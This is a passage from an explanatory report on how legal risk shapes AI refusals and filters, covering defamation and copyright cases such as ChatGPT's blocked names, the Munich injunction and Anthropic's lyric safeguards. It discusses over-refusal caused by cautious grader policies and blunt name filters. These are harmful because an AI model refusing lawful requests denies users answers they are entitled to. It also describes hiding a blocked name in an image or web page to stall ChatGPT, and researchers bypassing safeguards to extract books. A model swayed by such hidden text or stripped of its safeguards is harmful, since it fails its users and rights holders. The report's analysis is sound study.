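The probability in the formula is the chance that the grader will find a violation, which may be very different from the chance that a court would. The grader applies its developer's policy, so if cautious lawyers wrote a policy that prohibits more than the law does, the model will learn that policy and may follow it perfectly.

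Legal uncertainty also differs from uncertainty about a user. If one tenant in ten is really a stalker, refusing everyone prevents some harm. But if lawyers see a 20% chance that the law forbids chatbots to give out home addresses at all, then either all the answers are unlawful or none of them are. A developer that built this estimate into its training, with a refusal threshold of 9%, would still have its model refuse everybody, and there would be an 80% chance that all those refusals were legally unnecessary. Even if a later ruling showed that the answers had been lawful all along, the grader would go on penalising them until somebody rewrote its policy.

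### Safe completion

OpenAI's safe-completion method adds a third option to answering or refusing. It trains a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within policy. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to either answer or refuse, for the electrical settings needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which changes with the wording, and paid too little attention to what its answer contained.

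In the first of two stages of safe-completion training, researchers show a model a user's request and the rules for a category such as privacy or erotic content, and record its reasoning and reply. They then train the model to produce the same reasoning and reply without being shown the rules. It learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out restricted detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

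In the second stage, graders score each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

r = h × s

A reply with a severe violation scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is, while a borderline violation gets a partial safety score. A reply can also earn helpfulness points indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

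Some invented scores show how this changes the tenant's case. Say a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, and a partial answer, which explains how to search the property records and offers to draft the notice, scores 0.6 and is certainly safe. If the full answer has a probability p of being a severe violation, its expected reward is 1 − p, so the model should switch to the partial answer once p exceeds 40%. If the partial answer scored 0.9, the model should switch once p exceeds 10%. A better partial answer therefore lowers the level of risk at which the model should withhold the full one. If the full answer were certain to be only a minor violation, with a safety score of 0.7, the model should give it, because its reward would be higher than the partial answer's 0.6.

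OpenAI changed its written policy on illegal activity at the same time. Under the old policy, a model had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would make the harmful act materially easier, so a model may now give a broad overview of common car-theft methods. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

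Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, generating four replies to each. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, the first released model trained with safe completion. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made replies to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Across the experiments, its remaining mistakes were less severe and its safe replies were more helpful. The controlled result deserves more weight because o3 and GPT-5 also differ in many other ways.

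"Safe" here means that a reply complied with OpenAI's policy, so the study can't show whether the new models are closer to what the law requires. More than half of the prompts concerned illegal or dangerous activities. The other topics named are erotic content, hate speech and private information, which leaves defamation and copyright largely untested. The method also makes caution harder to notice, because the tenant who gets directions to the property records might not realise that the model has withheld anything.

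### The layers around the finished model

A developer can change what users see from a trained model without retraining it. One way is a system message, which is text the company inserts into a conversation before the model replies. OpenAI used one in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 more conversational, and could use one to tell a model not to give out addresses. Business customers may not know that a system message exists or what it contains, although OpenAI has promised to disclose significant changes made this way in its own consumer products.

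An output filter may be as simple as a check for a particular person's name. OpenAI offers moderation tools to its business customers, but developers seldom publish a full list of what their own filters block. A company can also send a sensitive conversation to a different model, as OpenAI began doing in 2025 for users in acute distress.

The last layer is the contract with the user. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, state that people who break the rules or get around safeguards may lose access, and that the rules are no substitute for legal requirements. Such terms can't stop a model from printing an address, but they may help the company argue afterwards that the user was to blame.

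### Why a trained refusal is harder to undo

An engineer can delete a filter's rule without changing anything else. A trained refusal comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model uses the same weights to translate, write code and answer other questions, so training it to refuse one kind of request can change its replies to requests that merely resemble it. A model that learns to withhold home addresses might become evasive about the addresses of shops. OpenAI lists this kind of unintended generalisation among the reasons its models don't fully follow the Spec.

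In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model that was supposed to improve the length of replies. Less than a week later it withdrew the whole update because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI didn't explain the cause, but a change meant for one aspect of the model seems to have affected another. Withdrawing an update is a quick fix if someone notices the problem at once. It is much less attractive a year later because it would also undo a year of improvements.

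Models trained with safe completion learn to reason from the rules as they stood during training. If OpenAI later relaxes a rule in the Spec, existing models will still reason from the old version. The company says it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so some delay is normal.

A trained refusal is not permanent, because developers retrain their models often. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. But a new model will have the same refusal as the old one if the developer reuses the policy and graders that produced it. How often this happens is not public. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights, such as either of the two that OpenAI released in August 2025, can retrain it or leave out the developer's filters, so the developer can't enforce a refusal or remove one from copies that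 people already have.

### How design changes the liability

The way a developer builds a system also affects the developer's chances in court. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley examined three areas of American law (defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death) using the kinds of harmful output that testers provoke from models. They found many obstacles to holding anyone liable, and concluded that both Section 230 immunity and liability depend heavily on technical details. They urged courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

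In the tenant's case, a system that only quoted the county's property record would have the stronger claim to immunity and be less likely to name the wrong house. So a lawyer's warning about addresses could lead a developer to build a better search tool instead of training the model to refuse.

The legal rules may also affect whether a developer adds a filter or retrains the model. If courts ask whether a company left a harmful output uncorrected after a complaint, as the lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government predicted, the company needs a remedy that works within days. A filter works that quickly and leaves a dated record that the company acted. Retraining is slower, and its effect on any one sentence is harder to prove.

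### How to recognise a legal motive

A model might refuse the tenant because its developer fears a privacy lawsuit, wants to protect people from stalkers, or wants to avoid bad press. Outside companies can also influence the developer, since Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry and card networks decide whose payments they handle. Several of these reasons may apply at once.

Even a rule that the developer labels as legal may have another purpose. The first Model Spec, from 2024, illustrated its rule on complying with the law with a request for shoplifting tips. Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that explaining in general how to commit a crime is usually protected speech in the United States. He thought OpenAI could refuse for the sake of its image, but shouldn't have pretended that the law required it. The 2025 policy that allowed an overview of car-theft methods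 supports his reading, because OpenAI attributed the change to its models' growing ability to handle nuance and didn't cite any change in the law.

OpenAI's example of a business plan for a tobacco company supports the same conclusion. The model should help, and it breaks the Spec if it first demands an ethical justification. Tobacco kills far more people than shoplifting, and a general answer to either request would usually be lawful in the United States. The two requests differ in whether the user's project is legal, which has little to do with whether anyone could sue OpenAI. These are only two examples from different versions of the Spec, but they suggest that a rule about "the law" can be mainly about users' conduct.

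The circumstances in which a model refuses are often a better guide to the cause than the refusal's label. If a model prints a poem whose copyright has expired but refuses one still in copyright, the law is the likely reason, because the two poems are equally harmless. A refusal that appears only in countries with a particular statute also suggests a legal cause. If a model refuses in a phone app but answers on the same company's website, the app store's rules are a better explanation than the law. A refusal that disappears when a business customer uses the model under its own brand may have been about reputation, or the contract may have moved the legal risk to the customer.

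Timing can help link a change in what a model refuses to a specific legal claim if the change was narrow and came soon after the claim. OpenAI says that most updates to its Model Spec come from public feedback, internal problems, changes in its policies, and new products. A court ruling could lead to an update through a change in policy, but OpenAI doesn't list rulings separately.

Precedent lock-in is hard to detect from a refusal's persistence alone. If a refusal outlasts the legal risk, the developer may have kept it out of inertia, or it may never have been about the law. Showing lock-in therefore requires evidence of the legal motive from when the developer adopted the refusal, such as a public explanation, a court filing, or a boundary that matched the law at the time.

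## Defamation: false statements about real people

The best-documented case of a developer blocking a chatbot's answers after a legal threat involves defamation. An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, and about a year and a half later ChatGPT still could not print his name, although no court had ordered this. Courts have since begun to rule on false statements by AI systems, and their reasoning would often favour remedies other than blocking.

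### What a claimant has to prove

In Delaware, where Starbuck sued Google, a claimant must show five things, which Adams listed in her opinion: the statement was defamatory, the defendant published it to a third party, it referred to the claimant, the third party would understand its defamatory meaning, and it caused injury. "Publishing" means communicating the statement to anyone besides the claimant, so one other chatbot user is enough. But chats are private, and people who find a false answer about themselves usually can't tell who else has seen it.

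American claimants must also prove fault, largely because of *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and contained some factual errors. An Alabama jury awarded $500,000 to L. B. Sullivan, the Montgomery city commissioner who supervised the police. The US Supreme Court overturned the award and held that a public official must prove actual malice. It reasoned that critics who had to guarantee every fact would also keep quiet about true things. The rule leaves some false statements without a remedy in order to prevent the excess caution that economists' models predict.

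The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states set a lower standard, usually negligence, for private people, as long as they required some fault. A public figure needs "clear and convincing" evidence of actual malice, which is more than civil claimants normally need.

### Whose state of mind counts

Recklessness here means that the publisher seriously doubted the statement, not just that it failed to check. A newspaper's reporter and editor either had doubts about the statement or didn't. The staff of an AI company know that its models sometimes invent things, but they don't know that a particular sentence about someone is false.

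Claimants have tried several ways around this. Mark Walters, a radio host, argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a model it knew would make mistakes, but lost. Starbuck, whose case is continuing, argues that Google designed its AI to defame him and ignored his complaints.

The line between public and private figures is another problem, which First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh discussed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (2023). A reporter writing about a senator knows that the actual malice rule applies, but an AI system probably can't reliably tell a public figure from a private one. Volokh thought precautions meant for private people might therefore soften a model's answers about politicians too. He also expected companies to limit output that names real people, though he saw considerable merit in liability.

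### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In early 2023 ChatGPT was producing a false story that Brian Hood, a mayor in the Australian state of Victoria, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to respond. The dispute ended that April when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The deadline probably came from Australian law, which requires a claimant to send written notice before suing and generally gives the publisher 28 days to offer amends.

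OpenAI's filter blocked much more than the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever a response would have included Hood's name, even if the user had asked about his whistleblowing. Few people noticed until late November 2024, when a Reddit user asked why "David Mayer" had the same effect. Others then found four more names.

| Name | Known background | Likely reason for the block |
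|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue in 2023; OpenAI agreed to filter false statements | The legal threat |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | Complained publicly in 2023 about an invented harassment scandal; never sued | Possibly the complaint |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT delete his data | Possibly a deletion request |
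| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | No known complaint | Unknown |
| David Faber | No known complaint | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Shared by many people | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

The block was an output filter in the consumer version of ChatGPT. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, pointed out that the filter did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. So the models could still write the names. OpenAI never explained the difference. Its agreement with Hood may have covered only ChatGPT, or OpenAI may have expected business customers to take responsibility for their own products.

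OpenAI didn't reply when Ars Technica asked about the list, but it told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name. That confirms such a tool existed but doesn't explain why it flagged anyone else. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards of presenting speculation as knowledge. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this. Even without OpenAI's confirmation, the agreement and the timing are strong evidence that the settlement led to the block on Hood's name. They don't explain the block on Zittrain's name, and a company's silence is weak evidence. Ars Technica also found that ChatGPT would print the name of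 Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, so the filter did not cover everyone who had sued the company.

The filter blocked the name David Mayer regardless of which person it referred to. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A New York Times article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* describes how one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already been confused with a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list who had used his name. Nobody has shown that the professor was the reason for the block. The filter was also easy to abuse. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering inside a picture of a mathematics problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. A website could have hidden the name in its pages to keep ChatGPT from summarising them.

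OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" by 3 December 2024. It is less clear what happened to the other five names. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, was still complaining about Turley's treatment in April 2025. But OpenAI has never published a list of blocked names, and no one seems to have tested them systematically since.

The block on Hood's name meets most of the conditions for precedent lock-in. OpenAI added the filter after a legal threat and kept it after the dispute ended, although no court had found the company liable. It is unclear whether the legal reason for the filter had weakened. If OpenAI had removed the filter and ChatGPT had repeated the story, Hood could have sued with proof that the company knew the story was false. The agreement may also have required OpenAI to keep some kind of filter, although a promise to remove false statements would not normally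 require it to block a name.

### Why Walters lost

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Nobody had accused him, and he wasn't a party to the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the answer and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

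In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, summarised by the law firm Haynes Boone. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had repeatedly warned of errors and the answer contained contradictions and other warning signs. Riehl had not believed it either.

Cason also found that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since no developer could then run a language model, however careful it was. On actual malice, OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce such errors, and Walters did not challenge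 the testimony.

The remaining ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the suit so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. He notes that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if warnings alone defeat them, and that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. Haynes Boone adds that the result might differ if the reader believed the answer, many people received it, or someone had already complained to the developer.

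The decision did not require ChatGPT to refuse questions about people. Cason credited OpenAI for its warnings and its work on accuracy, which is a reason to keep answering with caveats. OpenAI had blocked Hood's name about two years earlier in response to a threat to sue under Australian law, but the block also applied to American users.

### How a complaint changes the case

Starbuck had complained to Google long before he sued. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent the company letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit date from 14 August or later.

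Those dates matter because a complaint can give a company the specific knowledge that Walters could not prove. Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department, not to the people responsible for its AI's output. Adams would not assume at this stage that the lawyers had no responsibility for that output, since managing such a product is a team effort. She wrote that the letters might have identified the same false statements, and that the right people might have read them and done nothing. Starbuck will have to prove that after discovery.

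Google also pointed to its warnings to users as a defense. Adams put the question off because she had no evidence of which users saw which warnings. She noted that Google had cited no case on whether a warning protects a company accused of deliberate defamation. Starbuck's accusation that Google acted deliberately rests partly on the chatbot's statement that Google had built a "deliberate, engineered bias" into it. Adams let him use the statement for now, but it is very poor evidence because language models readily make up accounts of how they were built.

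Starbuck also alleges that the AI made up sources for its claims. This allegation may help him more, because courts have treated a fabricated story as evidence of actual malice, and they could treat an invented source the same way.

If the case succeeds because of the letters, developers will have a strong reason to act quickly on complaints about particular people, and the quickest action is to block the person's name. They will have less reason to act on falsehoods that nobody has reported, so people who never learn what a chatbot says about them would gain nothing.

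### A stronger American case

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a better claim than either Walters or Starbuck. In late 2024, its customers began cancelling contracts. Some explained that they had read in Google's search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success and sued Google in March 2025, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

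The complaint lists $388,000 in lost contracts, including one customer's $150,000 order, and Wolf River estimates that it lost about $25 million in sales in 2024. Wolf River will probably count as a private figure, so it would have to prove only negligence. Google said it had acted quickly once it knew of the problem, but when the report appeared in November 2025, a search for complaints about Wolf River still produced the false claim.

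No court has ruled on the substance of the case. A federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, told the Times that she expects AI companies to settle any case they might lose. Meta settled Starbuck's first suit without filing a formal response. Other claims go to private arbitration, as happened with Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing had confused with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. If Brown is right, published rulings will come mainly from weak claims such as Walters's and will make the law look safer for developers than their lawyers believe it is.

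### The Munich injunction

In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to anyone who typed a certain publishing house's name in January 2026. Choosing that suggestion produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results. It said the publisher was known for dubious practices, described its supposed subscription traps and advised customers what to do. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, which did not mention the publisher.

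The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The Regional Court of Munich granted an injunction on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

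German courts had previously treated search engines as indirect contributors to other people's wrongs, with a duty to act only when someone alerted them to an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The main reason for treating search engines leniently is that nobody could use the internet without them. The court found that this reason didn't apply to the summaries, which are a convenience because users can already find pages through ordinary links. Google could also compare a summary with the linked pages without contacting their authors.

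Google argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court answered that a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The summary carried no warning that it might be unreliable, and it would be of little use if users had to check every link.

Google also pointed out that the offending text no longer appeared. Later summaries even included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" company, according to the translation published by PPC Land (2026). This wasn't enough to avoid an injunction, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. Each violation can now cost Google up to €250,000. For a system whose output varies, a filter is probably the surest way to obey such an order, even after the false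 claims have stopped appearing.

The court left open whether a duty to check should begin only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. It also rejected two of their requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a debt collection company. The claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

Google responded that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). In June, Google was preparing to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026), and no result is public so far. In Germany, appeals over temporary injunctions end at the regional appeal court, so this one cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court.

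The appeal court in Hamm imposed a similar duty under unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed a further appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) groups the Munich and Hamm decisions with a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabricated statement and a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle. Vetrugno sees the German courts as converging.

A Berlin court reached the opposite result four days after the Munich judgment, though in a trademark case. Google's AI had described cheap imitations of branded perfumes, and the court held that Google was not using the brand names as its own. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the rulings by noting that the Berlin summaries stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to its source, whereas the Munich summary added claims and advice of its own.

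### Fault, proof and warnings in four countries

English and Australian defamation law protects speakers much less than American law does. Neither country seems to have a judgment on a chatbot's false statements yet, so the last row of the table gives only their general rule.

| | United States | Germany | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Actual malice for public figures, usually negligence for private people | Not needed for an injunction, but needed for damages | Not needed, but the claimant must show serious harm to reputation | Not needed, but the claimant must show serious harm to reputation |
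| Truth | The claimant usually has to prove the statement false | The defendant has to prove a damaging statement true | The defendant has to prove it true | The defendant has to prove it true |
| Warnings to users | Helped OpenAI in *Walters*, undecided in *Starbuck* | Being able to check the links was no defence in Munich | Part of the context in which a court reads the words | Part of the context in which a court reads the words |

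The absence of a human author helps defendants in the United States, where the claimant has to prove what somebody knew, but it could hurt defendants in England and Australia. Both countries have a defence for publishing on a matter of public interest, but the defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement served that interest. A developer would struggle to show that anyone held that belief about a sentence nobody had read. The Munich court reasoned similarly about free speech, giving the AI's opinions less protection because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

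These differences would matter to a company like Wolf River. In Minnesota it spent about seven months arguing with Google over which court should hear the case. In Germany it could have sought an injunction without proving fault, as the publishers did. They got theirs about four months after the false summary appeared. English law would require it to show serious financial loss, and its cancelled contracts might well be enough. In Australia it probably could not sue for defamation, because it has about 200 employees and companies with ten or more generally can't.

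### What developers changed

No developer has publicly attributed a trained refusal to a defamation ruling. Most of the publicly known changes affect the product around the model, and several followed threats or criticism rather than court judgments.

Google's Gemma is a family of small models offered mainly to software developers. At the end of October 2025, about a week after Starbuck sued Google, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to the company to complain that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Within days Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, but kept it available to developers through the API. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. The timing suggests that Blackburn's letter prompted the decision, but a senator's complaint carries political as well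 as legal risk, and Google didn't mention liability.

Meta's settlement with Starbuck had a wider effect than a defamation judgment could have. His complaint was about false statements of fact, but Meta said afterwards that its work with him had both improved the accuracy of its AI and reduced "ideological and political bias". No court would have ordered Meta to reduce political bias, because defamation law does not require political balance. Meta gave no details, and outsiders can't tell what its models now do differently.

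It is harder to tell whether models have also learned to avoid named people, as Volokh predicted, because privacy rules and training to admit ignorance can produce the same refusals. *Walters* gives developers a legal reason to train models to admit ignorance, because OpenAI's work on reducing errors helped it win, but developers also have commercial reasons to want accuracy and hedged wording.

Citing sources offers limited protection. The false summaries about Wolf River and the Munich publisher both included links, but the linked pages did not support the claims, according to the Minnesota complaint and the German court respectively. A link helps if the system checks that the page contains the statement. The Munich court thought Google could make that check, and the Berlin court gave weight to links that matched the statements. German law may therefore push AI answers back towards quoting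 and summarising their sources closely, which would reduce false statements while still letting AI systems discuss the subject.

### Nuisance claims and real victims

Techdirt regards blocking names as a cheap way to get rid of people who threaten to sue. The developer doesn't have to determine whether a complaint is justified. Using the figures from the one-dollar example, if a blocked name comes up in 10,000 conversations a year and each answer is worth $0.05 to the developer, the block costs the developer $500 a year, probably less than a lawyer would charge to answer one threatening letter. Users lose answers worth $10,000 a year.

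Techdirt would instead hold users liable when they publish a chatbot's false claim without checking it. That works for a journalist who prints the claim, but Wolf River's customers didn't publish anything. They read the answer and cancelled their contracts, and a rule that they should have checked it would not bring the business back.

The Munich court also reasoned that when a search engine links to a false article, the victim can sue the article's author, but when an AI system makes a claim that appears in none of its sources, there is no other author to sue. If the company had to act only on obvious violations, some victims could not stop the statement at all. This is a good argument for making the company correct the error, but it doesn't justify blocking the person's name. Google's later summaries told users that the publisher was a different company from the dubious one, which helped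 the publisher more than silence would have. OpenAI's filter gave Hood no such correction, and it also kept ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower.

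## Copyright: lyrics, books and characters

Unlike OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name, Anthropic's safeguards against reproducing song lyrics are required by a court order. Since January 2025, Anthropic has had to keep these safeguards on its Claude models and apply similar ones to new models. It agreed to this partway through a lawsuit that is still running, and no judge has decided whether it is liable for any lyrics that Claude printed.

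### Training and output

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and publish a work. It covers the wording of a song or the look of a cartoon character, but not facts, ideas or style. An AI developer could infringe copyright when it copies works to train a model, and again when the model reproduces them for a user. A refusal prevents only the reproduction, and would not make unlawful training copies lawful.

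Developers still use refusals to defend their training. Their main defence in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken, and the effect on the original's market. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, is more likely to qualify. A model that reproduced whole books would compete with them, so safeguards against this strengthen the claim that training had a different purpose and did little harm to sales.

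Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. The plaintiffs, a group of authors, had not alleged that Claude gave any user an infringing copy. Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to catch such copies, and he compared this to the limits on Google Books, which shows readers only snippets. If infringing outputs did appear, he wrote, the plaintiffs could bring a different case. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, in a settlement that left claims about outputs open.

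In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence of harm to their market. Meta had trained its Llama models not to repeat memorised text, and tests designed to extract the authors' books produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any one book. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) notes that Chhabria also warned that in many circumstances training would not be fair use. He worried mainly that models could flood a market with competing works, even if none of those works copied a sentence.

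Neither judge said a developer must block infringing outputs, and neither decision binds other courts. But both developers won on training in cases without infringing outputs, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping the safeguards.

### Memorisation

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If the same text appears many times in the training data, the model may memorise it, so that given the first line it predicts the second, and so on to the end. Song lyrics are especially prone to this because many websites carry the same words. Developers try to remove duplicates before training, but some get through.

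A model that refuses to reproduce a book may still have memorized it. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the start of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel, even though the researchers didn't try to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures aren't a fair ranking.

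### The price of a song

American copyright law lets owners claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The court can usually award $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Owners generally qualify only if they registered the work before the infringement began, as large music publishers normally do.

| Claim | Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
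|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' first suit against Anthropic | 500 | $375,000 | $15 million | $75 million |
| Publishers' second suit against Anthropic | about 20,000 | $15 million | $600 million | $3 billion |

The highest figures match press reports of the amounts at stake. Ars Technica's *Anthropic gives court authority to intervene if chatbot spits out song lyrics* puts the possible cost of the first suit at more than $75 million, and Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* puts the second at $3 billion.

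The award depends on the number of works, not the number of times a model prints them. If an answer earns a developer $0.05, as in the earlier one-dollar example, printing one song for 10,000 users would earn $500, less than the smallest normal award for that song. A developer without a licence therefore has a strong reason to refuse a registered song altogether. Germany and England have no such fixed sums, and owners there usually claim their loss or a reasonable licence fee, though a court can also order the developer to stop.

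### How Anthropic came to promise lyric refusals

Eight music publishers, including companies belonging to Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in Tennessee in October 2023 over the lyrics of 500 songs. A month later they asked for a preliminary (temporary) injunction requiring Anthropic to stop Claude from printing their lyrics and to stop training future models on them.

Claude was already refusing some of these requests. When the publishers' own expert asked for the words of Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive", Claude replied that it couldn't give full lyrics "due to copyright restrictions". Anthropic (2024) quoted that reply in its brief opposing the injunction and said it had always had safeguards, including limits on Claude's output and training to recognise text that might infringe copyright. The safeguards did not always work, and the publishers and their agents had obtained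 lyrics from Claude as early as June 2023, about four months before they sued, but had not told Anthropic.

In the brief, Anthropic also said that it added safeguards after the publishers sued, "to prevent a reprise of what Plaintiffs did". It told the court that an injunction was unnecessary because these safeguards were part of the model and would stay in place indefinitely. Developers rarely link a change in a model's behaviour to a lawsuit so plainly. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the problem as solved, but its statement is still much better evidence that the lawsuit led to the change than timing alone.

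The case moved to California in 2024. At a hearing that November, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended an agreement about the safeguards, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). The two sides signed one on 30 December, and Lee made it a court order on 2 January.

### What the agreement requires

Under the *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (Concord Music Group and Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic must keep its existing safeguards in its current models and products. It must also apply safeguards to the text input and output of new language models and products "in a manner consistent with" the existing ones. Anthropic may redesign the safeguards as long as it doesn't materially reduce their effectiveness.

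While the lawsuit lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic that the safeguards are failing. Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, saying either how and when it will fix the problem or that it doesn't intend to. The publishers can then ask the court to step in, and Lee can enforce the agreement.

A developer can normally drop a refusal when it trains a new model, but Anthropic has to keep this protection in its new models. It could replace a trained refusal with an equally effective output filter.

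The agreement also lets the publishers complain about lyrics reproduced "in whole or in part" and about derivative works, such as an adaptation of a song. It has no exception for short quotations or parody, both of which can be lawful. Anthropic is free to reject a complaint about a lawful quotation, but it then risks a court dispute over a few lines of a song, and blocking the quotation would be cheaper.

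The agreement also gives no end date for Anthropic's duty. It resolved part of a request for a preliminary injunction, so Anthropic could argue that the duty ends with the case. Universal said the deal was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails*, but the agreement states that nothing in it is an admission of liability.

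Anthropic's agreement with the publishers is the clearest known case of a legal event fixing a model's behavior in place. It is not yet precedent lock-in, because the publishers' claim is still pending and the legal reason for the refusals hasn't weakened. It would become lock-in if the courts protected Anthropic from liability for lyric outputs and the company kept refusing anyway. The agreement took away Anthropic's freedom to stop refusing, but its practical effect is hard to judge, since Claude refused lyrics before the lawsuit and Anthropic had already promised to continue.

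### Safeguards as evidence against the developer

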